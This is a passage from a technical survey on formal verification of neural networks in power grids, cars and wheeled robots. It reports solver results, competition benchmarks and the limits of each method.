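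min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b),

a layer of ReLUs can compare the margins in pairs, and further layers can compare the results until one number is left. With margins of 30, 12, 45 and −5 MW, the first layer gives 30 − ReLU(18) = 12 and 45 − ReLU(50) = −5. The second gives 12 − ReLU(17) = −5, and the negative result reveals a broken limit. Comparing n margins takes n − 1 extra ReLUs, and the rewriting is exact.

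The test used a network with ten layers and 1,000 ReLUs that predicts settings for a 300-bus grid with 68 generator limits. Each load could vary by 25% in either direction, and scaling the limits made the query easier or harder. The test ran on a server with an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v4 processor and a 40 GB Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Generator limits, share of nominal | Verdict | Gurobi | alpha-beta-CROWN |
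|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | counterexample | 43 s | 6.0 s |
| 90% | counterexample | 37 s | 5.6 s |
| 100% | counterexample | 35 s | 5.7 s |
| 110% | counterexample | 39 s | 5.6 s |
| 120% | proved | timeout at 3,600 s | 18 s |

The reported speed-up of about 200 times comes from a single query, in the last row. It is a minimum because Gurobi had not finished. The speed-up for counterexamples was about seven times.

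These verdicts are exact because alpha-beta-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks. They show only whether a limit can be violated, whereas the 2020 method also gave the size of the violation. The network failed the check at the nominal limits and again at limits 10% higher. Chevalier and colleagues do not report trying to repair the network, so the influence is again recorded as "none reported".

Line limits are harder to include. Line flows follow from the power balance at every bus, and alpha-beta-CROWN had no way to take such equations as constraints. The authors propose moving them into the objective. Suppose the task is to minimise a margin m subject to a balance equation e = 0 and a limit g ≤ 0. The verifier minimises

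m + λe + μg

instead, for some λ and some μ ≥ 0. Wherever the constraints hold, the added terms are zero or negative, so the new minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin. Gradient steps on a GPU then adjust λ and μ to raise the bound, much as alpha-beta-CROWN already adjusts β.

The paper describes this step as lossless. That is guaranteed for linear problems, but when some ReLUs are undecided, even the best λ and μ may leave the bound below the true minimum, and only splitting can close the gap. The paper does not build the step into alpha-beta-CROWN, and it tests the step without splitting, on a network with four ReLUs for a four-bus grid. Gurobi proved that no violation was possible for six different settings of the line limits. The method as tested is incomplete, since the new bound proved this for only two of the six.

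### Why AC physics is harder

Under the AC equations, the power that enters the grid at a bus is a sum of products of voltages, so the MILP becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program. A ReLU becomes linear once its state is fixed, but a product of two unknown voltages stays nonlinear however narrow their ranges are. The solver therefore has to split the voltage ranges as well as the ReLUs, and no fixed number of splits makes every case linear. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload for a neural network on the 39-bus grid, in which the problem was still unsolved after five hours.

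They turned to a more basic kind of network, which takes the voltages at all buses and predicts the resulting power injections and line currents. It does not choose generator settings. Its correct output is a known quadratic formula, and the property is a limit on the difference between the formula and the network. Their method, Sequential Targeted Tightening, bounds this difference as follows:

1. Replace every product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable Xᵢⱼ, so that the objective becomes linear. Do the same with products of the ReLUs' binary variables.
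2. Require only that the matrix of new variables is positive semidefinite, a convex condition that all true products satisfy. This gives an upper bound on the error, usually a very loose one.
3. Derive further constraints by multiplying known inequalities. For an x between 0 and 2, for example, multiplying x ≥ 0 by 2 − x ≥ 0 gives X ≤ 2x, where X stands for x².
4. Add the constraints that the current solution violates most, solve again and repeat.

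Adding all the constraints at once would overwhelm the solver. The 14-bus problem has 398 linear inequalities, which give 158,404 pairwise products. In one run, adding 32 of these products over four rounds made about 2,500 others hold as well.

Every round gives a valid bound that is at least as tight as the one before. But the method is incomplete, because the relaxed constraints also admit matrices that no real set of voltages can produce, so the bound may stay above the true worst error. For comparison, Gurobi ran on the original quadratic problem for the same amount of time. The reported ratio is Gurobi's upper bound divided by the method's, so a ratio above 1 means the method's bound was tighter.

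| Buses | ReLUs | Mean ratio, active power | Mean ratio, reactive power | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 12 s |
| 57 | 50 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 274–325 s |
| 118 | 75 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 773–836 s |
| 200 | 100 | 949 | 273 | 2,297–2,560 s |

The paper does not name the hardware. It plots the bounds for a few selected outputs but does not assess their size, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether any of these networks was accurate enough to use. Gurobi did better than the new method on some queries, especially where the quadratic part was convex. On one query about squared voltage in the 57-bus grid, Gurobi found the exact answer almost a hundred times faster than the new method got close to it. No influence from this work is reported.

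### Training on worst-case bounds

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, first posted in October 2025 by researchers from the same Danish university, uses worst-case bounds to train the network. An earlier method of theirs ran MILP verification during training, but it needed several networks and a slow optimisation at every step. The new method uses CROWN, the bound propagation on which alpha-beta-CROWN builds, without any splitting. It computes an upper limit on the worst violation over the whole input region and adds it to the training loss. Linear bounds enclose each product. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, for example, xy is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and at most x and at most y. These bounds are incomplete, but they are enough for training, which only has to lower the limit.

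The paper compares two designs. The "power" network predicts the generators' outputs and voltages, and a conventional solver then works out the rest of the grid's state. Bounds cannot be computed through that solver, so they cover only the generators. The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas give all other quantities from those voltages, so every type of limit can have a bound. Both designs have three hidden layers, with 75 to 100 units per layer in the power networks and 100 to 250 in the voltage networks.

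After training, a binary search using alpha-beta-CROWN bounded the worst violation. The search tries a smaller value if the tool proves that the violation cannot exceed the current one, and a larger value if the tool finds a counterexample. A timeout counts as a failed proof, so the final figure is always a valid upper limit but may be well above the true worst case. The searches ran on a university computing cluster, and some were cut short by the time limits of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

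The table shows how far the voltage networks can exceed a generator's active-power limit, in "per unit" (multiples of a fixed base value). In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training with worst-case bounds.

| Buses | Worst of 5,000 test samples | Certified upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 |
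| 300 | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the two columns. For the 793-bus grid, the new training narrowed that range from 0.75–3,820 to 0.76–4.66, a large gain for anyone who needs a guarantee. But the worst violation on the test samples hardly changed on the two larger grids and rose on the two smaller ones, so much of the improvement probably comes from networks that are easier to bound rather than networks that break their limits less. According to the paper, the huge figures for ordinary training result from loose bounds and short time limits.

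The clearest success was in line flows on the 57-bus grid, where the certified violation fell from 10.96 to zero. This proves that the predicted voltages never imply an overloaded line. However, the voltages also imply a demand at each load that differs somewhat from the demand the network received, which makes the certificate less useful. The new training worsened this mismatch on the 793-bus grid, where agreement at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The largest certified voltage violation on that grid was 0.35 per unit, or 35% of the nominal voltage, which the authors concede may be too high for operational use.

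The only recorded influence of verification is on training. The new method trained the networks with incomplete bounds and then used alpha-beta-CROWN to measure the result. The earlier MILP-based method used exact verification during training.

### The ml4acopf benchmark

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory turned AC optimal power flow into a public benchmark for verifiers, ml4acopf, which is part of VNN-COMP. The first part of each network is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts the solution from the active and reactive demand. The second part uses squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids to calculate how far this solution violates the constraints. The researchers built this calculation into the network because the competition's format for properties did not support trigonometric functions.

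The verifier has to prove that a violation stays below a given threshold, for one of four kinds of constraint:

- power balance: the net power at each bus equals the sum of the flows on its lines;
- thermal limits: the flow on each line stays within its range;
- generation bounds: each generator's active and reactive output stays within its range;
- voltage bounds: each voltage magnitude stays within its range.

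The input region is a set of changes around one demand profile with a known valid solution, so the properties are local, whereas the 2020 bounds covered 60% to 100% of every load. The proposers chose the regions and thresholds so that a simple gradient-based attack finds no counterexample. The benchmark therefore leaves out failures that such an attack would find, and its results cannot show how often such networks break their limits.

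*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs, corresponding to 11 to 201 loads. Four of that year's seven tools entered the benchmark. One of them, SobolBox, searches for counterexamples by sampling and cannot give a valid proof. In 2026 the benchmark moved from the competition's extended track to its regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. According to Ladner and colleagues, it had 9 networks and 69 queries, with a total time budget of 11.5 hours, or ten minutes per query on average.

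A tool that is complete for ReLU networks is not necessarily complete on this benchmark, because the second part contains curved functions. Neither competition report mentions that the verdicts affected a network someone planned to use, so the recorded influence is "none reported".

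## Cars: motion prediction, cruise control and camera networks

Some neural networks in cars choose a manoeuvre from a short list of measurements, such as speeds and distances. Others detect what is on the road from camera images. Exact verification suits the first kind better, because the inputs are few and an engineer can write the property as inequalities between physical quantities. The studies below come from universities and public research institutes, so they show what verifiers can do with such networks rather than what carmakers do with them.

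### A highway motion predictor

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) at the Bavarian research institute fortiss proposed formal verification as an alternative to the tests used in safety certification, and tried it on a motion predictor for self-driving cars. Safety standards require tests that exercise the branches in a program's code. A network of smooth units has no branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion and shows almost nothing. In a ReLU network every unit is a branch, and there are far too many combinations to test.

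The predictor takes 84 numbers that describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It returns a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration as a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves). The property is that if a vehicle is on the car's left, the mean velocity to the left stays below a threshold.

To check it, the study translated the networks into a MILP with a method from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017). That paper used the method, which is a complete verifier, to compute the largest input change that a classifier tolerates. It also found that extra processor cores sped up the solver almost in proportion, up to a limit. Here the method ran on a 12-core Google virtual machine and computed the highest leftward velocity that each network could suggest with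 a vehicle on the left.

| Layers × units | Highest mean velocity to the left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 × 60 | timeout | not reported |
| 4 × 60, limit of 3 m/s only | proved | 11,060 s |

For the largest network, the solver reached its time limit without finding the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. The proof is easier because the solver can stop as soon as its upper bound falls below 3 m/s. To find the maximum, it must continue until the upper bound meets the best value found so far. As with the digit classifiers, network size does not reliably predict solving time. The network with 20 units per layer took almost twenty times as long as the one with 25.

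All the networks were trained on the same data, but their worst cases differ by more than a factor of four. At 0.47 m/s a car takes over seven seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane, and at 2.11 m/s it takes less than two. The training data had been checked beforehand and contained no such risky manoeuvres, so clean data alone did not stop the networks from suggesting them. The verification results could have guided a choice between the networks, but the paper reports no such choice, and the recorded influence is "none reported".

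If the limit applies to the mean of the whole mixture, a network can also satisfy the property while predicting a sizable chance of a swerve. A distribution that puts 80% of its weight on staying in lane and 20% on moving left at 3 m/s has a mean of only 0.6 m/s, so it would pass a limit of 1 m/s.

### How a single decision can guarantee a whole journey

The highway property is open-loop, meaning that it concerns one suggestion and not what happens to the car afterwards. For adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, the important property is closed-loop: the car never hits that vehicle. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for deriving this property from an open-loop property of the controller, for journeys of any length.

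Let p be the gap between the cars and v its rate of change, which is negative while the gap shrinks. The network picks a relative acceleration a at least every T seconds. Full braking has strength B. The argument has four steps.

1. Define the safe states as those with p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v². A car that brakes fully needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing in, so from any safe state full braking still prevents a collision.
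2. Define the allowed decisions. Full braking is always allowed. Any other a is allowed only if the car could still brake in time after holding it for T seconds, that is, if 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)². A further condition rules out cases where the gap would reach zero and reopen within those T seconds.
3. Prove that allowed decisions keep the car in safe states, including the moments between decisions. This step uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.
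4. Verify that for every safe state, the network's output is an allowed decision.

Safety for the whole journey then follows by induction, because the car starts in a safe state and each allowed decision by the network leads to another safe state. Only the fourth step involves the network, and it is an ordinary open-loop query. The third step does not need repeating when someone retrains the network.

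The paper sets T = 0.1 and B = 100. Suppose the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25. Under full braking, the car needs a distance of 25²/200 = 3.125 to stop closing the gap, so the state is safe. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 while the closing speed stays at 25, and a collision is unavoidable. If it brakes fully instead, the gap is 3 and the closing speed is 15, which requires a distance of only 1.125. One of the paper's networks made a bad decision close to this state, and the simulated car crashed.

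### Verifying a curved condition

The conditions in steps 1 and 2 contain squared terms, but standard verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues so built a second method, Mosaic, around nnenum, an existing complete verifier for ReLU networks. Mosaic encloses each curved boundary between straight lines and divides the input region into pieces with purely linear conditions. It then uses nnenum to list every part of each piece where the network might break the property.

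Some of these parts are false alarms caused by the straight lines. But within each part the network is a single linear function, so an SMT solver can check the original curved condition there with only the network's inputs as unknowns. For cruise control, these are the gap and the relative speed. This last check makes Mosaic provably complete for piecewise-linear networks.

Two controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and checked for gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The times are for a laptop with an AMD Ryzen 7 PRO 5850U processor and cover four settings, ranging from no linear enclosure of the curved conditions to a fine one.

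| Controller | ReLUs | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 128 | not stated | 47–92 s |
| Large | 256 | counterexamples found | 87–300 s |
| Large, retrained | 256 | proved, except at very small gaps | 70–277 s |

A finer enclosure did not reliably help. It filters out more false alarms but also creates more pieces to check.

About 3% of the large controller's inputs led to unsafe decisions. Because Mosaic returns all the unsafe regions and not just one counterexample, the researchers could retrain the controller with about 13% of the simulated drives starting inside those regions. After two rounds, the only unsafe decisions left were at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where the researchers suggest that a simple emergency brake take over. The verifier confirmed that retraining had removed nearly all the failures, so the evidence for the improvement doesn't depend on test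 accuracy.

Two assumptions limit how far the proof applies to a real car. The first is that the car ahead drives at a constant speed. The proof covers journeys of any length, but not those in which the car ahead brakes, which is the situation cruise control most needs to handle. The second is the braking strength, B, which is set to 100. The paper gives no units, but if they are metres and seconds, this is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, while a car on a dry road can brake at about the acceleration of gravity. With a realistic B, there would be fewer safe states and the network would have to brake much earlier. An engineer could use the same method to model weaker brakes and a car ahead that brakes, but would then have to redo the proof in step 3 and probably train a new network.

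The method is also limited in scale. The largest networks the authors verified had 270 ReLUs. However, they say the bottleneck for further case studies is that few existing controllers are safe over an unlimited time in the first place.

### Tools that follow the car over time

The more common approach is to simulate the controller and the car together, using sets of states instead of single states. A yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, compares tools that do this. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its cruise control problem. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and updates its output every 0.1 seconds. The car starts at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which then brakes at up to about 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of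 about 52 metres at the initial speed.

All four tools in this year's competition proved the property. On a server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor, immrax took 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. But immrax solved a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously rather than every 0.1 seconds.

None of the four tools is a complete verifier. They compute over-approximations, which are sets that contain every state the car can reach and usually some that it can't. If such a set touches the danger zone, the tool may be unable to determine whether the car could get there, in which case it returns "unknown". On one version of a double-pendulum problem, CORA returned "unknown" although CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved the property.

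The cruise control problem is also easy. By our calculation, if the car behind ignored the braking and held its speed, the gap would shrink in the worst case from 79 metres to about 67 in five seconds, still well above the required 52. A controller that did nothing would therefore satisfy the property, which covers only those five seconds, even though the gap would fall below 52 metres less than two seconds later.

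Teuber and colleagues gave earlier versions of such tools a harder task, using the large controller from their own study but only 0.009% of the states that their method had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR produced no answer in any configuration tried. Over-approximation is a particular problem near the edge of the safe states, where even a slightly enlarged set includes unsafe states. A guarantee for unlimited time has to cover the states near the edge. When the researchers left them out so that NNV could finish, they could "verify" even the controller that was known to crash. Six general-purpose exact solvers, given up to 12 hours for each query, reached no verdict on either of the large controllers.

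Cruise control has since entered VNN-COMP as well, with a 2026 benchmark called "adaptive cruise control non-linear" that has one network, 50 queries and an average time limit of 100 seconds. It is available only in a new file format that, unlike the old one, allows nonlinear conditions. The name and format suggest properties of the kind that VerSAILLE produces, but Ladner and colleagues publish no description of the network or the properties. The benchmark belongs to the extended track, where alpha-beta-CROWN earned the maximum score, so no other tool did better on it. Scores are relative to the best tool, so they don't show how many of the 50 queries alpha-beta-CROWN solved. No influence is reported for this benchmark or for the ARCH-COMP problem.

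### Traffic signs and object detection

Cheng and colleagues suggested that networks with low-precision weights might be easier to verify. The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP includes an extreme case, binarised networks, in which nearly every weight is either +1 or −1. Each of these weights takes one bit of memory instead of the usual 32, so the largest of the networks fits into about 0.23 megabytes instead of 7.1. This makes binarised networks attractive for the small computers in vehicles.

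Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained three of these networks to recognise 43 classes of German road signs. They also tested two of the networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the classes the countries share.

| Image size | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
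| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 81.5% | not tested | not tested |

The property is local robustness when every pixel can change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels, presumably out of 255. Three images for each of three networks, tested at five sizes of change, make 45 queries, each with a limit of 480 seconds. The queries use at most nine different images, so at least 34 of the 43 sign classes have no image in any query.

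Each unit in a binarised network outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its input, so its output jumps at zero, whereas a ReLU's output is continuous. The function is flat on both sides of the jump, so an attack cannot use its slope to work out how to change the image. A verifier can still split each unit into two cases, but PyRAT's developers, for example, claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

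The other benchmark with a clear link to driving uses a reduced version of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. The alpha-beta-CROWN team replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. The reduced network takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and divides them into 13 × 13 cells with five candidate boxes each, 845 in total. The property is that under any small change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, so a counterexample has to make every box fail. Detecting an object that isn't there does not violate the property, although a falsely detected pedestrian could make a car brake hard on a motorway. The benchmark has 72 queries, with an average time limit of five minutes.

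Like ml4acopf, both benchmarks moved from the extended track to the regular track in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of the queries in the 2026 regular track, but that average covers 24 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Neither competition report mentions the verdicts affecting a network in use, so the recorded influence is again "none reported".

The reduced detector is still far from a network that could run in a car. Its input has 8,112 numbers (52 × 52 pixels in three colours), while a one-megapixel camera produces three million per image, about 370 times as many. The controllers are even smaller. Sasaki and colleagues note that no network in their competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

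### Fog, dirt and other real changes

Even a proof for a full-size detector would not settle much about driving if it covered only small pixel changes. Take a simple model of fog, in which a share t of the light from every point gives way to a uniform grey of brightness 230. A pixel of brightness x then becomes

(1 − t)·x + 230·t.

With t = 0.3, the brightness of a dark pixel rises by 60 levels, from 30 to 90, which is four times the largest change in the traffic-sign benchmark. A splash of mud on the lens can change a pixel by 200 levels, although it leaves most of the image unchanged. The drop in accuracy from German to Belgian signs is a milder example, since no pixel-level proof around a German test image covers a sign of another design.

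Allowing larger pixel changes does not solve the problem. A region wide enough to contain the foggy image also contains every image in which each pixel changes independently by up to 60 levels. Some of these images no longer show a readable sign, so a counterexample among them would not show whether the network fails in fog.

The alternative is to vary the physical cause instead of the individual pixels. In the fog model, the image depends only on t, and linearly, so a verifier can treat the formula as an extra first layer and check all values of t from 0 to 0.3. The query then has one input instead of thousands, which usually makes it much easier to solve. The model is crude because real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, but a better model that used the distance to each point would still need only a few inputs.

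VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks that follow this idea. In the first, researchers at Stony Brook University trained an image generator to draw the view from a car with another vehicle at a given distance ahead. The generator has five inputs: the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN and a newer tool, Vibecheck, each solved 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Both ran on a cloud server with an Nvidia A10G GPU, and the time limit averaged 17 minutes per query. The eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, which suggests that even large networks can be verified when they have few inputs.

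A counterexample here is hard to interpret because the estimator may have misjudged the distance, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. A proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

The second benchmark, MetaRoom, comes from indoor robotics, but it tests camera movement, which also matters for cars. It uses rooms scanned as dense clouds of points, from which a program can compute the image a camera would record at any position. The networks must recognise the same object while the camera shifts or turns slightly. Three tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 99 of the 100 queries in 2026, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at motorway speed covers in less than a millionth of a second.

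To fit the competition's format, the MetaRoom team also replaced the camera's position with lower and upper limits on each pixel's value. This causes the same problem as pixel changes, since most images within those limits do not correspond to any camera position. A proof still holds for real camera movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera could take, so even a complete verifier cannot always decide whether the property holds for real camera movement.

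## Wheeled robots: choosing a navigation policy by proof

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error with rewards, and the result depends heavily on chance. Two runs that start from different random weights can produce controllers that have the same success rate but behave differently in situations neither has encountered. A developer therefore needs another way to choose between them. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used a complete verifier to choose among 780 candidate controllers for a small wheeled robot.

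The task is mapless navigation, in which the robot receives the direction and distance of its target but has no map and detects obstacles only with distance sensors. The study used the Turtlebot 3, a low-cost research robot about 14 by 18 centimetres. Seven laser beams, 30° apart, cover the half circle in front of it and measure distances of up to one metre. These seven readings and the target's angle and distance are the nine inputs to the policy, a neural network that maps observations to actions. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and three outputs, which score the possible moves: 5 cm forward, a 30° turn to the left, or a 30° turn to the right. The robot makes the move with the highest score and reads its sensors again.

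The researchers deliberately kept the policies small, with 16 units per layer and three moves. Earlier policies for the same robot had 64 units per layer and five moves. The robot did about as well with the smaller policies, and they were faster to verify.

### 780 policies with similar success rates

The study compared three training algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each move. Reinforce changes the weights directly so that well-rewarded moves become more likely. PPO does the same, but it uses a second network to estimate how promising a situation is and limits how much the policy can change in one update. All three used the same rewards: +1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision, a small reward for getting closer to the target, and a tiny penalty for each step.

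The researchers ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds and saved five snapshots per seed at different points in training, which gave 260 policies per algorithm. They kept only policies with a success rate of at least 96% during training, so the success rates gave little reason to favour one over another.

### The six properties

Three properties concern collisions. "Forward collision" covers every input in which

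- the middle beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres,
- the other six beams read between 0.2 and 1 metre,
- the target is at least 0.2 away on the network's scale of 0 to 1, in any direction.

The policy must not choose "forward" for any of these inputs. The beams start at the robot's centre and its body takes up the first 13.5 cm, so the obstacle is at most one step (5 cm) from the body. The other readings guarantee enough room to turn, so a safe move exists. "Left collision" and "right collision" are the same property with the obstacle on the beam 30° to the left or right of the middle.

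These regions exclude some ordinary situations. If the robot directly faces a flat wall 16 cm away, the two beams next to the middle one read about 18.5 cm (16/cos 30°). This is less than the required 20 cm, so none of the three properties applies.

The other three properties concern progress. Without a map, it is hard to state that the robot eventually reaches its target, so the researchers checked whether it can get stuck turning on the spot. Most of the readings after such a turn are predictable. The turning angle equals the angle between the beams, so after a right turn the readings l₁, …, l₇ are replaced by l₂, …, l₈, and only l₈ is new. The target's distance stays the same, and its angle changes by 30°. A query contains one copy of the network for each step and equations that link the readings across steps.

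- Alternating loop: the policy turns right and then left. The robot is back where it started with the same readings, and since the policy is deterministic, it will repeat the two turns forever. The query has two copies of the network, or 64 ReLUs.
- Left cycle and right cycle: the policy turns the same way 12 times in a row, which completes a full circle. Each query has 12 copies, or 384 ReLUs.

These are closed-loop properties of a very limited kind. They need no model of the room because the robot never leaves its position.

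### Verdicts and solving times

The researchers ran all 4,680 queries on Marabou, an SMT-based complete verifier, with limits of 12 hours and 2 GB of memory per query. They do not name the processor. Queries about collisions usually took seconds, those about alternating loops took minutes, and those about 12-step cycles took a few hours. Each cell in the table gives the number of policies, out of 260, with a counterexample, followed by the number with a proof.

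| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 / 12 | 254 / 6 | 197 / 63 |
| Left collision | 259 / 1 | 255 / 5 | 196 / 64 |
| Right collision | 258 / 2 | 252 / 8 | 207 / 53 |
| Alternating loop | 260 / 0 | 145 / 115 | 214 / 45 |
| Left cycle | 56 / 77 | 5 / 185 | 26 / 198 |
| Right cycle | 56 / 61 | 120 / 97 | 30 / 198 |

Verification timed out on 9.6% of all queries. All of these were 12-step queries, so about 29% of the 12-step queries had no result, including more than half of those for DDQN.

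Of the 780 policies, 752 had a counterexample to at least one collision property. Checking for loops as well raised the number of failing policies to 778. The two that passed were both trained with PPO. All 778 that failed had succeeded in at least 96% of cases during training.

A gradient attack, which searches for a violation by following the slope of the network's output, would have filtered policies faster than Marabou but missed more violations. Amir and colleagues tried one on the collision properties, and it found 1,421 of Marabou's 2,126 counterexamples. For policies trained with PPO, the algorithm that produced both surviving policies, it found only 345 of 600. The attack started from a single point in each region, so more starting points would probably have narrowed the gap.

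A policy can also lose a property it once had as training continues. In 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, a policy that never got stuck in a full cycle was followed by a later snapshot from the same seed that did. Engineers therefore need to verify the snapshot that they will deploy.

### What the researchers chose

To compare the two remaining policies, the researchers measured each one's "bravery", meaning how close an obstacle straight ahead can be before the policy rules out driving forward. A binary search with Marabou found this distance to within a centimetre, usually in minutes. One policy may drive forward when the obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 metres away, while the other never does below 0.88 metres. The sensors only reach one metre, so the second policy avoids driving towards almost anything it can detect. It would take longer routes and might never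 reach a target close to an obstacle. By the researchers' criteria, the braver policy is better.

The documented effect of verification was therefore to help choose which network to run. The researchers used its verdicts to cut 780 candidates to two, then ranked those two with further queries. This was a case study on a laboratory robot, and no manufacturer or operator took part in the decision.

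They also ran rejected policies on a physical Turtlebot and report that these policies showed the predicted flaws, with some examples on video. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or any results for the two policies that passed, so the physical tests support the rejections but not the final choice.

The two passes are weaker still because, according to the appendix, the researchers counted a collision only if the score for "forward" beat the alternatives by a set margin. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, so each had its own margin: 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. In 75% of the decisions sampled from each algorithm's policies, the gap between the two best scores was smaller than that algorithm's margin. A policy with a "proved" verdict can therefore still drive into an obstacle if "forward" wins by less than the margin. For the loops, the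 researchers divided the margin by the number of steps.

The 778 rejections remain valid because each rests on a clear-cut mistake. However, passing the checks does not prove that the other two policies never cause a collision when a safe move exists. The collision queries take only seconds, and repeating them for those two policies with a margin of zero would have settled this, but the paper reports no such run.

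### Why a yes-or-no verdict ranks policies poorly

A filter that rejects 99.7% of candidates is not much help to a developer who has only ten. All ten will probably fail, and the results will not show which is the least bad, because the verifier reports "counterexample found" whether a policy fails on a single input or on half the input region.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proposed measuring the violating share of the region instead. For a property with input region P, the violation rate is

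VR = (size of the part of P where the network breaks the condition) / (size of P).

Computing the violation rate is the #DNN-Verification problem, where "#" stands for counting. Take the network from the opening section, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2. The condition y ≤ 0.9 fails for x between 0.9 and 1.1, a violation rate of 10%. The condition y ≤ 0.5 fails for x between 0.5 and 1.5, a rate of 50%. A complete verifier would report that both conditions can be violated and might return the same counterexample, x = 1, for each.

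The exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether a region contains inputs that break the condition and whether it contains inputs that meet it. If the region contains only one kind, all of it counts as violating or safe. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. For the condition y ≤ 0.9, five rounds of halving leave pieces of width 1/16. Two of them violate the condition throughout and two are mixed, so the violation rate lies between 6.25% and 12.5%. Further halving narrows this range but never reduces it to a single value, because no cut falls exactly on 0.9. The method therefore treats the inputs as numbers with a fixed number of decimal places, which makes the procedure finite and the result exact only at that resolution.

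Marzari and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems. A count has to settle every piece of the input region, whereas a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds.

### Exact and probabilistic counts

The same paper introduces CountingProVe, a probabilistic method that does an exact count on only a small part of the region:

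1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the region at their median along one input, so that each side holds about half of the violations.
2. Keep one side at random and repeat, s times in all.
3. Count the violations in the remaining piece exactly and multiply by 2^s.
4. Divide the result by a safety factor 2^β, do the whole procedure t times and keep the smallest answer.

The guarantee holds however unevenly the cuts divide the violations. Each violating input survives a random choice with probability ½, so the estimate in step 3 is correct on average. An estimate that is never negative exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^−β. The smallest of t answers is therefore too high with probability at most 2^−βt, which is less than 1% once βt reaches 7. The result is a lower bound on the violation rate that holds with known confidence.

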